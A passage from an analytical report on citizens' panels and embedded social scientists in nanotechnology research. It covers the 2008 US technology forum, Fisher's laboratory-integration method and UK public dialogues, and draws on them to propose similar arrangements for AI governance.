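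The panellists had heard more about nanotechnology than the general public. Cobb argued that they resembled most Americans in knowing little about it, since 58 percent had heard little or nothing, but the figure was 81 percent in a national survey that Kahan, Braman and colleagues conducted in December 2006 (*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, 2008). An advertisement for a month of discussion about brain chips attracts people who are already interested in the subject.

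### What the six panels recommended

All six panels doubted that existing regulation was adequate. Some wanted a new agency, and others wanted a stronger US Food and Drug Administration. All six also wanted more public information, including more panels like their own.

Five of the six panels wanted research funders to put treating disease ahead of enhancing healthy people. Five also asked for fair access, for safety monitoring with international standards, and for public and private investment to get the most out of the technology. Four wanted ethicists to have a formal role in decisions, four wanted privacy protected, and four asked what health insurers should cover. Three worried about military or terrorist use, three about the environment, and three about the right to refuse an enhancement.

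Hamlett and colleagues presented the overlap between the reports as significant. It is weaker evidence than six separate panels would have provided, because all the panellists read the same document, questioned the same experts and talked to one another online. Some recommendations are also too general to act on. A funding agency could follow the advice to put treatment before enhancement, but a call for "careful monitoring" leaves most of the decisions still to be made.

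### How the panellists' opinions changed

The two questionnaires showed that panellists became better informed, more worried and more likely to have an opinion.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that benefits exceed risks | 82% | 66% |
| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| No opinion on whether risks or benefits are greater | 55% | 3% |
| Think benefits are greater | 23% | 46% |
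| Think risks are greater | 6% | 28% |
| Correct answers to six factual questions | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Prefer meeting in person to meeting online or a mixture | 33% | 70% |

If 55 percent of the panellists had no opinion on risks and benefits at the start, 82 percent of the panel cannot have been fairly certain that the benefits were greater. The 82 percent figure must come from a differently worded question or from only part of the panel.

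Worry rose by more than the organisers' figures show. The 65 percent leaves out panellists who had no feelings on the matter, about a third of the panel at the start. If we include them, using the fuller tables in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?*, about 42 percent were worried before the forum and 80 percent after it.

On another question, leaving out people who were unsure exaggerated the change. Hamlett and colleagues reported that the share who thought medical insurers should pay for most enhancements fell from 74 to 55 percent. Cobb's table, which includes those who were unsure, shows a fall from 40 to 38 percent. Many of those who had been unsure decided that individuals should pay, and the share holding that view grew from 14 to 32 percent. Anyone reporting on a panel should always state how many people answered each question and how the "don't knows" were counted.

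The panellists also learned to distinguish between uses of the technologies. Support for an implant that detects disease early stayed at 89 percent, while opposition rose from 14 to 36 percent for bionic eyes with a zoom and from 30 to 51 percent for sending information from one brain to another. Yet 98 percent were hopeful about the technologies both before and after. Cobb noted that ordinary national polls find the same preference for medical uses, so a month of meetings may not be needed to discover it.

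After the forum, panellists felt more able to take part in politics but were less likely to believe that officials would listen to people like them. The average score for that belief fell from 6.78 to 6.6 out of 10. The drop is too small to show much by itself, but Cobb thought a plausible cause was that the organisers had promised only to circulate the reports as widely as possible.

### What a before-and-after test can show

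Asking the same people the same questions twice lets researchers measure how much their answers change. The increase in knowledge is the most convincing result. Cobb's second scoring method for the factual questions gave no credit for a lucky guess, deducted a point for a confident mistake and added an extra point for a confident correct answer. On this scale, which runs from −6 to 12, the average rose from 3.7 to 9.0. However, the questions were mostly about definitions that the background document had taught, such as what "nanotechnology" refers to.

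A before-and-after survey like this cannot show what caused a change. Cobb acknowledged that the forum had no comparison group and that panellists were talking to friends and family throughout the month. Some may have changed their minds because of something they read on the first evening, and others may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. The group of respondents also changed, with 85 people answering on risks and benefits before the forum and 68 after it. The results also cannot show what the American public would think after the same month, because the organisers did not choose the panellists at random.

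Cobb used the two questionnaires to check whether, as some scholars fear, the minority in a group adopts the majority's view because more people repeat it, whether or not their arguments are better. If this had happened, each panel should have moved further in the direction it already leaned, and its members' opinions should have grown more alike. On risks and benefits, only the Arizona panel moved further in its original direction, and only the Wisconsin panel's opinions became more alike. The results for worry were similar. On hope, four panels moved slightly further in the direction they already leaned.

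Cobb concluded that social pressure could be ruled out, but the numbers are too small to show that. The panels had between 6 and 14 usable answers each, and the largest change in worry, in California, came from three people. Cobb also cautioned that these panellists had few strong opinions to begin with, and that the result could be different on a more contentious topic. AI is already contentious, so organisers of AI panels shouldn't assume that they will avoid social pressure.

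Cobb also found that gains in knowledge did not explain who changed their minds. The questionnaire may have tested the wrong facts, or people may have judged brain chips mainly by their values. When people learn more and then change their minds, the learning is not necessarily the cause.

### An experiment in which information divided people

Surveys found that the people who knew most about nanotechnology liked it best, so many commentators expected the public to grow fonder of it as they learned more. Kahan and colleagues tested this expectation with 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 read only a short, neutral definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on the benefits and one on the risks. Everyone then compared the benefits and risks on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning a more favourable view.

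The average was almost the same without the extra paragraphs (2.66) as with them (2.65), but the balanced text moved two groups in opposite directions. Kahan and colleagues identified the groups by asking about people's general outlook. Individualists, who dislike restrictions on private choices and markets, were more favourable if they had read the paragraphs (2.73 against 2.62). Communitarians, who are more suspicious of business and self-interest, were less favourable if they had read them (2.54 against 2.70).

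Because nobody answered twice, the design avoids the main weakness of the forum's questionnaires, which was that people could change an answer to look open-minded. The effect was modest, about a quarter of a point on the scale when we combine the two movements. People also read the paragraphs alone, with no one to question or argue with, so the experiment doesn't show whether a well-run discussion would reduce the division or increase it. Kahan and colleagues did not think the division was inevitable, and hoped that better ways of presenting information would help people with different values take in the same facts.

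The experiment by Kahan and colleagues also makes the forum's results harder to interpret. In the experiment, liberals who read the paragraphs were warier than liberals who had not, while conservatives who read them were slightly more favourable. The forum had about three liberals for every conservative, so some of its rise in worry may reflect the panel's political makeup. A panel with 20 Republicans might have ended up less worried, or more divided. Opinions on risks and benefits did spread out at five of the six sites. Cobb took this as a sign that nobody was giving in to the majority, but Kahan and colleagues would also have expected it when people with different values receive the same information.

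The experiment helps to explain why people who know about a technology tend to like it. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan pointed out that technology enthusiasts tend to hear about new inventions before others do, so their enthusiasm comes before their knowledge. Relying on volunteers for a panel on AI carries a similar risk, since the first people to notice the advertisement will probably be those who already follow the subject.

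### What the panellists thought of it

Fixed-answer questionnaires miss a good deal, so Powell and colleagues drew on interviews with the 14 Madison panellists before and after the forum. One recording was lost. The other 13 panellists all said they felt heard and comfortable in the weekend meetings, and most credited the facilitators. Only five said the same of the online sessions without reservation.

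The online sessions used text chat, and only some panellists could type in any one session while the rest watched. The organisers could fairly say that nobody dominated, though one panellist said this was unsurprising, since each person could type for only a sixth of the time. Others found the sessions chaotic and said they had no influence over how the organisers ran them.

The worst dispute was over what the panels could discuss. In two early sessions, panellists from every site raised more than 40 questions or comments about pollution, toxicity and safety at work. The moderators repeatedly told them these were off topic, because the forum was about human enhancement, not products such as stain-resistant trousers. A Native American panellist from Tempe asked how her people could be heard if they did not want the technology in their hospitals. After several attempts she wrote, "I give up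 trying to explain". Three of the six panels put environmental concerns in their reports anyway.

Powell and colleagues asked the national organisers why they had excluded these questions and got no reply. Moderators can reasonably set limits, especially when dozens of people are online at once. But the background document barely mentioned environmental and health risks, so panellists had to find out about them themselves. One panellist became "a lot more cautious" after reading about safety online, and wished she had seen the material sooner. Organisers who want to leave out an obvious subject should explain why in the invitation and let the panel overrule them.

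Even in the friendly weekend meetings, several panellists kept quiet to avoid an argument or to save time. One had reported on nanotechnology as a journalist and held back for fear of sounding like a know-it-all, so the others missed some of what the best-informed person in the room could have told them. Nearly 90 percent of panellists across the country agreed that their group's report reflected their own preferences, which is a good result, but such a report can still omit what panellists decided not to say.

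Only one of the 13 was confident that the report would have any effect. Most thought of the forum as a research project, and one joked about Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving strangers electric shocks.

These interviews have limits. Madison's panel was the best educated of the six. Its weekend facilitators also conducted the interviews, so the panellists may have been kinder about the weekend meetings than about an online system run by strangers. But the national questionnaire supports their view, as the share of people who preferred to meet online fell from 18 to 3 percent.

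Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), who had both helped to run the Berkeley panel, judged the forum more favourably in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*. They called it a "proof-of-concept" for involving the public in decisions about emerging technologies. They argued that it had shown that a national event was feasible, that the Danish method suited American political habits, and that lay people could write useful recommendations on a highly technical subject.

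They relied mainly on the panels' final reports, while Powell and colleagues concentrated on the panellists' experience. Both accounts can be right. Six groups of strangers produced thoughtful reports, which is good evidence that the method is workable, but it doesn't show that the online sessions were any good or that the organisers were right to restrict the agenda.

### The trouble with "ordinary citizens"

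The organisers wanted a panel of ordinary citizens, meaning people without advanced scientific training or a stake in the technology. According to their handbook, if such people could not master the relevant facts and discuss them properly, the case for giving the public access to decisions would fail on grounds of "public incompetence". The organisers also worried that strong opinions and emotions would distort the discussion.

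Powell, Colin and colleagues thought that nobody fitted this description, because everyone has some stake in technologies that affect their health, work and surroundings, and the panellists brought knowledge from journalism, law, teaching and many other fields. The organisers treated strong opinions as a problem in citizens but treated the experts as neutral, although all five were university academics, who often depend on funding for new technology. Powell and colleagues also suspected that 14 environmental activists would have caused more alarm than the 14 people whose employers were involved in the technology.

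This criticism is largely right, but an open invitation with no exclusions could fill a panel with lobbyists, who already have other ways to reach decision makers. A lottery avoids most of this problem because nobody has to decide who is ordinary. Some members will be activists and some will work in the industry, roughly in proportion to their numbers in the country. The organiser then needs to exclude only a few groups, such as paid lobbyists and employees of the commissioning body.

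The forum's rule would be unworkable for AI anyway. Businesses of every kind now use AI, so barring everyone whose employer is involved with it would exclude a large part of the workforce.

### Choices for a panel on AI

Recruiting by advertisement is cheap and quick, and may be good enough for a trial run of the background material, but a panel meant to speak for the public needs a lottery. Most people who receive an invitation will ignore it, and those who accept will tend to be more educated and more interested than the rest. The organiser should therefore invite far more people than there are seats, ask those who accept a few questions, and select the panel from them in a second draw with quotas.

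The forum's panel matched the public well on sex and age but poorly on politics. An AI panel should therefore have quotas for education, party and attitude to AI as well as for sex and age. If a national survey finds that half the public is more worried than excited about AI, then about half the panel should be too. This makes the result harder for either side to dismiss, and panel members have to defend their opinions to someone who disagrees.

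Organisers should pay panellists each day instead of at the end, and cover childcare and lost wages. Otherwise quotas for education and income will be hard to fill.

The two people who reviewed the forum's briefing knew a lot about public engagement and nanotechnology policy, but two people cannot represent every side of a dispute. Experts on AI disagree about basic matters, including whether the most serious dangers are possible future disasters or harms that people already suffer. A better group would include an engineer from an AI company, a researcher who fears a catastrophe, a critic who thinks such fears are a distraction, and someone from a trade union or consumer group.

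Where contributors to the briefing can't agree, each should write a short dissent, because a compromise text can hide the disagreement that the panel needs to discuss. The organiser should clearly mark which systems exist, which are in development and which are speculation. One panellist from New Hampshire complained that the forum's document had not kept these distinctions clear. After the first meeting, the panel should be able to request more material and choose at least one or two of the witnesses.

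*Online or in person.* The forum's experience favours meeting in person for the main discussions and for writing the report. Its evidence against online meetings comes from a text chat in 2008, so it applies less to video calls, which are now familiar to most people. Online sessions are sensible for questioning experts who live far away, if the groups are small enough for everyone to speak and the panel sets the agenda. Anyone without a good connection should get equipment and help.

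The organiser could also survey two further random samples on the same dates as the panel, giving one only the briefing and the other nothing. This would cost little compared with the meetings. If views change in the same way in all three groups, the news is the likely cause. That matters for AI, because companies may release several new models between the first weekend and the last. If the panel and the briefing group change together while the third group does not, reading the briefing was probably enough. Only a change confined to the panel would be good evidence for the value of the meetings.

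## Bringing social questions into the laboratory

Citizens' panels meet outside the laboratory, and the scientists whose work they discuss may never hear their recommendations. Academic work on ethics had a similar problem. *Specificity and Engagement*, a review of research on nanotechnology's ethical, legal and social implications, concluded that most of it did not tie its concerns to particular research or uses, so nanoscientists could do little with it. Socio-technical integration is an attempt to solve these problems by placing social scientists in the laboratory.

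### Twelve weeks with a visitor

The 2003 Act did not explain how to integrate social research with the science. Erik Fisher, then a humanities adviser to the University of Colorado's engineering college, developed a method there and later tested it from Arizona State University as Socio-Technical Integration Research. A study normally has five steps, by the accounts of Fisher and his colleagues:

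1. A visitor joins a laboratory for 12 weeks and watches the daily work.
2. The visitor looks for decisions as they arise, such as which material to use, instead of bringing a list of ethical topics.
3. At regular intervals, the visitor and a researcher take one decision and fill in a sheet with four boxes.
4. The visitor gives the notes back to the researcher, and they return to the sheet as the work moves on.
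5. The visitor repeats the study in a second laboratory in a similar field, in another country or region.

Because both laboratories in a pair have a visitor, comparing them can show how much the setting matters, but not what would have happened without one.

The table shows the four boxes. The nanotechnology example comes from Fisher's first study, and the AI example is invented.

| Box | What goes in it | Nanotechnology | AI |
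|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The situation that calls for a decision | How to grow carbon nanotubes inside a fibre | How long to test a model before release |
| Considerations | Everything that bears on the choice | The fibre's size and, later, mess and waste | A rival's release date, cost, and who would suffer from a missed fault |
| Alternatives | The options the researcher can see | One catalyst and, later, a second | Release now, delay, or release to a small group |
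| Outcome | What the researcher did | Switched to the second catalyst | The team's choice and its reasons |

Fisher distinguished three stages in how social considerations affect research. At first, they influence the work without anyone noticing ("de facto modulation"). Then the researcher notices the influence ("reflexive modulation") and may finally choose to do something differently ("deliberate modulation"). *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, which applied the method to pandemic research, counts emotions and assumptions about the public among the unnoticed influences.

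Reaching the second stage can take weeks, because many scientists at first deny that they make decisions. In *STIR*, a progress report by Fisher and Guston (2011), a laboratory director tells the doctoral student Shannon Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." One of Conley's participants later stopped mid-conversation and said, "I guess this really is a decision!" Conley had won the laboratory's trust partly by becoming good at its experiments.

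### The catalyst in Colorado

Fisher's first study lasted 33 months, including 12 weeks of close work with three graduate researchers in an engineering laboratory. One of them was trying to grow nanotubes with ferrocene, an iron compound that the laboratory director had specified. The student called it "messy", and Fisher used the remark to start a discussion about contamination, disposal and possible substitutes. At first the student could think of no other catalyst. A few weeks later the student tried ferrofluid, a liquid that contains magnetic particles. Ferrofluid worked where ferrocene had failed, and it became part of the student's doctoral dissertation.

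In *Laboratory Engagements*, Fisher (2008) reported that the same student also changed the disposal method and the experimental set-up and wrote safety rules. Two researchers who had resisted the discussions came to support them, and all three became more aware of the choices they were making.

The new catalyst was cleaner and worked better, so we can't tell whether concern about waste alone would have changed the student's mind. Fisher also judged the results of his own visit.

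### Results from thirty studies

The National Science Foundation then paid for a larger test, with 30 studies in 13 countries. The laboratories worked on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. Fisher reported that researchers came to see their work differently in 93 percent of the studies, discussed values more in 83 percent, and adjusted their procedures or the direction of their research in 66 percent.

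The visitors could use the four-box sheet as much or as little as they liked, which allows a rough comparison. The table converts Fisher's percentages into numbers of studies.

| Use of the sheet | Studies | Studies with a change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Occasional | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

This is the best evidence for the method, but it has several weaknesses. Visitors may have used the sheet most where researchers were already willing to change. Frequent use also produces more notes, which makes a change easier to find. Laboratories adjust their procedures all the time, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The visitors also reported on their own studies. A better design would have assigned the sheet at random and had someone who had not visited the laboratories count the changes.

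Some of the changes had little to do with society. Fisher reported that one laboratory had cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process. This should help persuade other directors to admit a visitor, but it doesn't show that the research served the public better. Conley's case is more relevant because one of her laboratories started a newsletter for patients.

Daan Schuurbiers, a Dutch philosopher, published the results of his two studies with biologists and biotechnologists in the Netherlands and the United States in 2011. After he asked critical questions about safety at a laboratory presentation, the group argued about it and several people started wearing lab coats again. Schuurbiers was more interested in whether scientists would question the values behind their research. Some noticed that their own views about the role of science in society were inconsistent. One student who had planned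 to put a human gene into a mouse used a mouse gene instead, because the human gene's origin was "a bit ethical".

Fisher wanted more proof. At a workshop in 2010 he asked Schuurbiers whether the concern about the gene had lasted or had any later effect, and Schuurbiers said he had only hunches. The anthropologist Anthony Stavrianakis, another visitor in the programme, described the exchange in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*. A sponsor should side with Fisher, since a thoughtful conversation is weak evidence of better research. But 12 weeks may also be too short to see how a scientist responds to a new doubt.

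The scientists often responded warmly. One told Schuurbiers that such discussions could be part of "each and every Ph.D. project". Another laboratory put a visitor's flip chart on its wall as a reminder that people think differently.

Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues (2019) reviewed the Arizona centre as a whole in *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering*. They held that engaged social science should produce academic knowledge and also help scientists and engineers reflect on their work and respond to society's concerns. This is a sensible standard for a sponsor to adopt. However, Fisher and Guston were among the five authors, so the review is partly a self-assessment.

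### Dependence on the host

Ana Viseu spent three years as the in-house social scientist at Cornell University's nanofabrication facility, outside Fisher's programme. In *Caring for nanotechnology* (Viseu, 2015), she wrote that she was on the facility's payroll and the only social scientist among about 30 staff. Her colleagues introduced her as the "ethics coordinator", although she was not an ethicist. When she learned to make nanoscale devices in the cleanroom, the director was pleased and planned to report it as public outreach.

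At one meeting, the staff discussed training videos for equipment users. Viseu suggested asking them what they found difficult. The room went silent, and the manager eventually offered to consult users who were "accommodating". Viseu concluded that social scientists in such posts were expected "to observe but not disturb".

Viseu also described the experience of two anthropologists, Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett, at an American synthetic biology centre. They were the only members who depended entirely on the centre's money, and the centre eventually dismissed Rabinow.

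Fisher's visitors were better protected, because a federal grant paid for the programme and their stays were short. Even so, some hosts called them spies. An outside salary removes the most obvious pressure to please the hosts, but visitors still need the laboratory's goodwill to get in each day.

### Whether the changes are too small

Stavrianakis thought the method had a deeper problem. He filled in the sheet more than a hundred times in a laboratory in Basel, where one researcher was developing a way to produce an antibiotic against resistant infections. Few drug companies were investing in antibiotics, so the researcher suggested involving cosmetics companies, since the drug also worked against acne. The researcher was not uncomfortable moving from a global health problem to skin care, and filling in the sheet did not change that. Soon afterwards, a large pharmaceutical company hired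 the researcher.

The researcher already understood his options, and Stavrianakis felt he had served only as a mirror. The sheet helped scientists consider other ways of reaching a goal, but the visitor had no standing to question the goal itself. Fisher shared the worry, and once said it might turn out that "we're simply doing the modern project better".

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, argued in *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* (2011) that research funders, companies and users largely settle a laboratory's purposes before any visitor arrives. His example was British crop science. After years of protest against GM crops, including the destruction of field trials, an expert panel advised the public funder in 2004 to give non-GM research higher priority. The funder began to do so in 2007, and laboratories then pursued different questions because their funding had changed.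 Wynne credited both the protesters and the scientists on the funder's committees who took their concerns seriously.

Wynne nevertheless admired Fisher's programme. He wanted funders, industrial sponsors and affected members of the public to go through similar exercises, so that the people who set a laboratory's goals would also have to examine those goals.

Fisher gave a practical answer to the charge that the approach was too modest. He told his visitors that scientists have a great deal of autonomy and that attempts to control them from outside had been ineffective. A visitor who arrives with demands may not be let into the laboratory. Schuurbiers also found that he had to begin with comfortable questions, such as safety, before he could ask harder ones.

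Supporters have also proposed a more assertive version, in which the visitor may raise values that the researchers have not mentioned. Smolka and Fisher report in *Technology assessment in science and engineering* that more than 80 studies have used the classic version, but few if any published studies have been designed around the assertive one.

The objection about purpose is convincing if an institution offers laboratory visits instead of public deliberation. It matters less if a public body has already discussed the purpose and the visitor's job is to see whether the researchers keep to that purpose.

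### Attempts with AI developers

Private companies have admitted visitors who raise social questions before. Smolka and Fisher described a study in the biotechnology industry, where researchers first saw social questions as outside their responsibilities but later accepted them as "part of the job". Phelps and Fisher (2011), in *Legislating the Laboratory*, took the method into a nanomaterials company to see whether pressure for speed crowded out care.

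Nobody appears to have published a 12-week study of this kind inside a company that builds frontier AI. The closest attempt is a series of more than 70 workshops at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants from product and research teams. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Google during that period, described the workshops in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*.

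Each workshop lasted one or two days. The organisers first talked to the team and wrote a story about a future in which its technology raised ethical problems. Team members then played the parts of users, regulators, affected communities and people who might misuse the product. They discussed whose interests were at stake and finished by writing commitments into the team's ordinary planning documents. The workshops went further than Fisher's classic method because the organisers encouraged teams to ask whether they were solving the right problem, and even whether to drop a goal.

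Lange and colleagues thought long placements might be impractical in a company. Their workshops were easier to arrange, but the evidence for them is weaker than Fisher's. Teams volunteered, so the sceptical ones probably stayed away. The organisers had no formal measure of results and did not systematically check whether teams kept their commitments. The engineers also imagined the views of affected people without meeting any of them.

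Universities have made uneven progress. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) reports interviews with academics who study fairness in AI. Several professors wanted to work more closely with social scientists, and one said that fairness should not be "just another machine learning problem". In other laboratories, contact with social scientists was superficial, and researchers heard about users' needs mostly through civil society organisations.

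### Terms for a visitor to an AI company

A small change matters more in an AI company than in a university laboratory. If a team at a large company adjusts how a model responds to distressed users, the change may reach millions of people within days. That strengthens the case for placing visitors in AI companies, but companies have more reasons than universities to refuse them.

*Access.* The visitor should be able to observe decisions about training data, the behaviour a model is meant to learn, safety tests and release. Engineers make some of these decisions and executives make others, so a visitor confined to one engineering team would miss many of them. AI companies that pledged in 2026 to admit outside evaluators have agreed to some of this access, but someone who tests a model sees only the results of earlier choices.

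The company needs a promise that the visitor will not reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, and the staff need a separate promise that the visitor will not report their remarks to managers. When Fisher studied researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, some feared that voicing a concern would bring unhelpful orders from above. Both promises need an exception for serious danger, and the contract should specify whom the visitor would tell.

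To protect the visitor's freedom to publish, the company could have 30 days to identify secrets in a draft, with no right to remove criticism. An independent reviewer would settle disputes. A university or public body should pay the visitor and guarantee them a job afterwards. Sending two visitors would also help, since Viseu found it hard to press a point when nobody in the room would support her.

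An organiser could improve on Fisher's evidence with few extra resources. If ten teams agreed to take part, a lottery could give five a visitor immediately and the other five a visitor three months later. All ten would keep the same short record of their decisions from the start, and someone who did not know which teams had visitors would count the changes. Ten teams would be too few to detect a modest effect, but the comparison would still be fairer than any in the nanotechnology programme.

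A visitor also needs to know what the public cares about. In the classic method the researchers choose what to discuss, so a concern that none of them shares may never come up. A citizens' panel could give the visitor a short list of concerns, such as a product's effect on children or on people's jobs. When a relevant decision arose, the visitor would raise the concern, write down the team's answer and report it to the panel, within the limits of confidentiality. The visitor would then speak for the panel instead of pressing personal opinions. This would also directly test Guston and Sarewitz's hypothesis that contact with the public changes research.

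## Getting decision makers to respond, and recognising token consultation

Public panels address most of their recommendations to ministers, regulators and research funders. British organisers ran several public exercises on nanotechnology between 2005 and 2008, and the results got very different responses from decision makers. One citizens' jury was still waiting for a promised reply nearly two years after it reported, while a set of workshops in 2008 helped decide how a funding agency would spend £15 million.

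### NanoJury UK

The founders of NanoJury UK were Doug Parr of Greenpeace, which had campaigned against GM crops, and Mark Welland of Cambridge University's Nanoscience Centre. They chose a citizens' jury, in which a small group hears witnesses and delivers a verdict in the form of recommendations. The Guardian joined as media partner, and a research centre at Newcastle University ran the sessions. *Democratic Technologies* puts the cash cost at £45,000 up to June 2005, plus much unpaid staff time.

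The jurors lived in and around Halifax, West Yorkshire. The organisers recruited some by writing to people on the electoral register and others through youth and community workers, because they wanted people officials seldom hear from. Singh's *The UK Nanojury as ‘upstream’ public engagement* reports 25 recruits, while *Democratic Technologies* reports 16 jurors, so some people probably dropped out.

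Singh, who worked on the project, explained that many community leaders were tired of consultations whose results officials ignored. The Newcastle team therefore let the jurors choose the first subject, and they spent eight evenings on young people, exclusion and crime. They then spent ten evenings of two and a half hours each on nanotechnology, with six witnesses. Each witness spoke for up to 15 minutes, left the room while the jurors worked out their questions with a facilitator, then came back to answer them. An oversight panel drawn from different interests chose the witnesses, including Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, who argued for a moratorium.

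The jury made 20 recommendations, six of them unanimous. All the jurors wanted plain-English labels on manufactured nanoparticles, and safety tests that treated each one as a new substance. They wanted the government to be more open about its spending on nanotechnology, to direct the money towards health and environmental problems, and to support work that would bring jobs to Britain. They asked scientists to communicate better. They also proposed a committee that included members of the public to decide when further juries should meet. They did not call for a moratorium.

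Four jurors presented the verdict in London on 21 September 2005. Jones described the event in *Nanojury UK*, on his blog Soft Machines. Adrian Butt, who chaired the cross-government group coordinating nanotechnology policy, promised to put the recommendations to that group and report back. He seemed pleased, and thought the jury had come close to endorsing what the government was already doing. He also warned that such exercises supplied "social intelligence" and would not determine policy alone. The jurors asked when the government would hold more juries, but its representative could not give a time, according to the *Report on the Presentation of the Provisional Recommendations of NanoJury UK* (2005).

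Singh wrote that the Department of Trade and Industry had promised a response "in the short term" but had neither sent one nor explained why. *Democratic Technologies* still listed the reply as undelivered in 2007. There was little outside pressure, since the Guardian was the only national newspaper to cover the verdict, and its piece was short. Jones suspected that a more hostile verdict would have attracted far more coverage. Decision makers may therefore find a moderate panel easier to ignore.

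Officials had some excuse. Parr admitted in *NanoJury UK* that the recommendations might look like "a mixture of the obvious and the implausible". According to one, nanotechnologies would only be good if they gave people more leisure time with their families, which no official in charge of nanotechnology could arrange. Working groups at the London event found that no part of government considered the jury's broader questions its responsibility. Even so, officials could have told the jurors in a two-page letter who was responsible for labelling and which of their requests the government refused.

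The government had responded in writing to the recommendations in the two national academies' 2004 report, so its Council for Science and Technology (CST) could check about two years later whether it had kept its commitments. The council reported good progress on measuring nanomaterials, with £9.9 million in grants, but found that knowledge of their toxicity was "little better than it was two years ago". It also noted that only three organisations had sent data to a new voluntary reporting scheme. Nobody could check the government's record on the jury's recommendations in this way, because it had made no commitments on them.

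### Why institutions found it hard to listen

*Democratic Technologies* was the final report of the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, which the government funded to record what organisers had learned. Jones chaired the group. Researchers from Involve, a London organisation that promotes public participation, did much of the work with a colleague from Cambridge. They studied six British projects, including NanoJury UK, and interviewed organisers, participants and officials.

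By 2007 four of the six projects had reported their findings to government or other institutions, but only one had received a formal reply. In that project, the People's Inquiry on Nanotechnology and the Environment, 13 residents of east London spent three workshops discussing whether to clean up polluted land with nanoparticles. They recommended waiting until scientists knew more about the long-term effects. The Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, had been a partner from the start and replied to the residents. It also published its own account of the project, *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology*. The reply doesn't seem to have changed policy, because the government had already persuaded industry to hold off on such uses, as CST confirmed.

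The group gave several reasons why other institutions found it harder to respond. One was that the organisation that funded a project was often the wrong one to respond to its recommendations. The government's science office provided most of the public money, but many of the recommendations were meant for the environment ministry, which had little say in designing the projects. The recommendations also involved several departments, since a single one might concern research funding, industrial policy and safety rules.

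Some officials also hoped to learn what the public thought of nanotechnology, but most people had no opinion to measure. Many officials had trained in quantitative sciences and were unsure what to do with the considered views of a dozen or so people. Staff had little time to attend and assumed that reading the final report would be enough. The government had published six aims for public engagement in August 2005, but it commissioned no project specifically to meet them, and nobody had agreed what would count as success.

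A narrow subject did not always produce specific advice. Only three of the east London group's 12 recommendations concerned nanotechnology and the environment, and only one dealt directly with cleaning up land, the question the Environment Agency had brought to the group.

The researchers recommended that officials take part before, during and after an exercise, and that institutions reply within three to six months, explaining which suggestions they would take forward, which they would not, and why. Replying in this way is less demanding than doing what the panel suggests. One participant said it would count as a success if officials "had listened to us but didn't agree with what we suggested".

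### A dialogue tied to a funding decision

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which led British funding of nanotechnology, had some practice in listening by 2008. Its staff met members of the public in a series of workshops in 2006, and Participedia, an online archive of public participation, lists a joint response from EPSRC and another research council. EPSRC also created a Societal Issues Panel in 2006, with the same standing as its advisory panels on research opportunities and the needs of industry.

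EPSRC was then planning a £15 million programme of grants for nanotechnology in healthcare. The subject was too broad for one programme, so the council consulted academics, doctors and companies and arrived at six possible topics. The Societal Issues Panel supported asking the public as well. Jones had announced the public's role and a launch date of the following summer in advance, in Soft Machines' *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology*.

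In spring 2008 the research company BMRB held two workshops each in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. There were 88 participants, 22 in each city (Jones, *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, Soft Machines). Scientists, social scientists and staff from the research council EPSRC also attended, and many participants took the EPSRC staff's presence as a sign that the council was serious.

Participants found something to like in all six topics, but they had clear preferences.

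| Topic | Participants' view | In the final programme |
|---|---|---|
| Early diagnosis and prevention | First choice, because people could act on the information | Yes |
| Delivering drugs to the right part of the body | Second choice, because of fewer side effects | Yes |
| Surfaces that kill or repel germs | Lower priority | No |
| Materials that help the body to repair itself | Lower priority | No |
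| Discovering new drugs | Lower priority, partly because drug companies seemed likely to benefit most | No |
| "Theranostics", devices that diagnose and treat automatically | Most misgivings, because people would lose control to a machine | No |

An advisory team of about a dozen experts made the final recommendation and chose the two topics that the public had ranked highest, early diagnosis and drug delivery. This match does not show that the public influenced the team, because the experts may have favoured those topics anyway. The best evidence that the public made a difference is Jones's remark, reported in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public* (Corbyn, 2008), that scientists had been "really excited" by theranostics, which the team did not choose. Jones advised EPSRC and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, so he had an interest in its success. EPSRC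 could have shown whether the public made a difference by asking the experts to rank the topics before they saw the public's ranking, and publishing both.

Corbyn's report in Times Higher Education implied that EPSRC had closed a field of research. Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, wrote to the magazine to correct this. The decision applied to a single programme, and scientists could still apply for theranostics funding in the ordinary way. EPSRC would also tell applicants and reviewers about the participants' concerns. In Corbyn's article, Jack Stilgoe of the think tank Demos said the real test would be how different the funded projects looked.

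Jones wrote in *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (Soft Machines, 2008) that the discussion was more focused than earlier ones because it was linked to a decision and covered a short list of topics. EPSRC also controlled the money, so it could act without persuading another department.

The drawback was that EPSRC and its advisers set the agenda. Participants could rank six uses of nanotechnology, but nobody asked them whether nanotechnology was the best way to spend £15 million on health. Singh had made a similar complaint about Halifax, where scientists and policy makers came to discuss nanotechnology and showed little interest in what the jurors had learned about crime and young people. The easiest way to get a response is to ask a question the institution already wants answered, but organisers who do this should leave time for the panel to say what the institution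 should have asked.

The American forum of 2008 had no short list of choices and no pending decision to inform, so its organisers and panellists had to seek policymakers' attention afterwards. According to *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, Guston arranged a briefing for interested members of Congress a year later, on 9 March 2009, and the Colorado panellists wrote an open letter asking their representatives to listen to the recommendations.

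### The charge of tokenism

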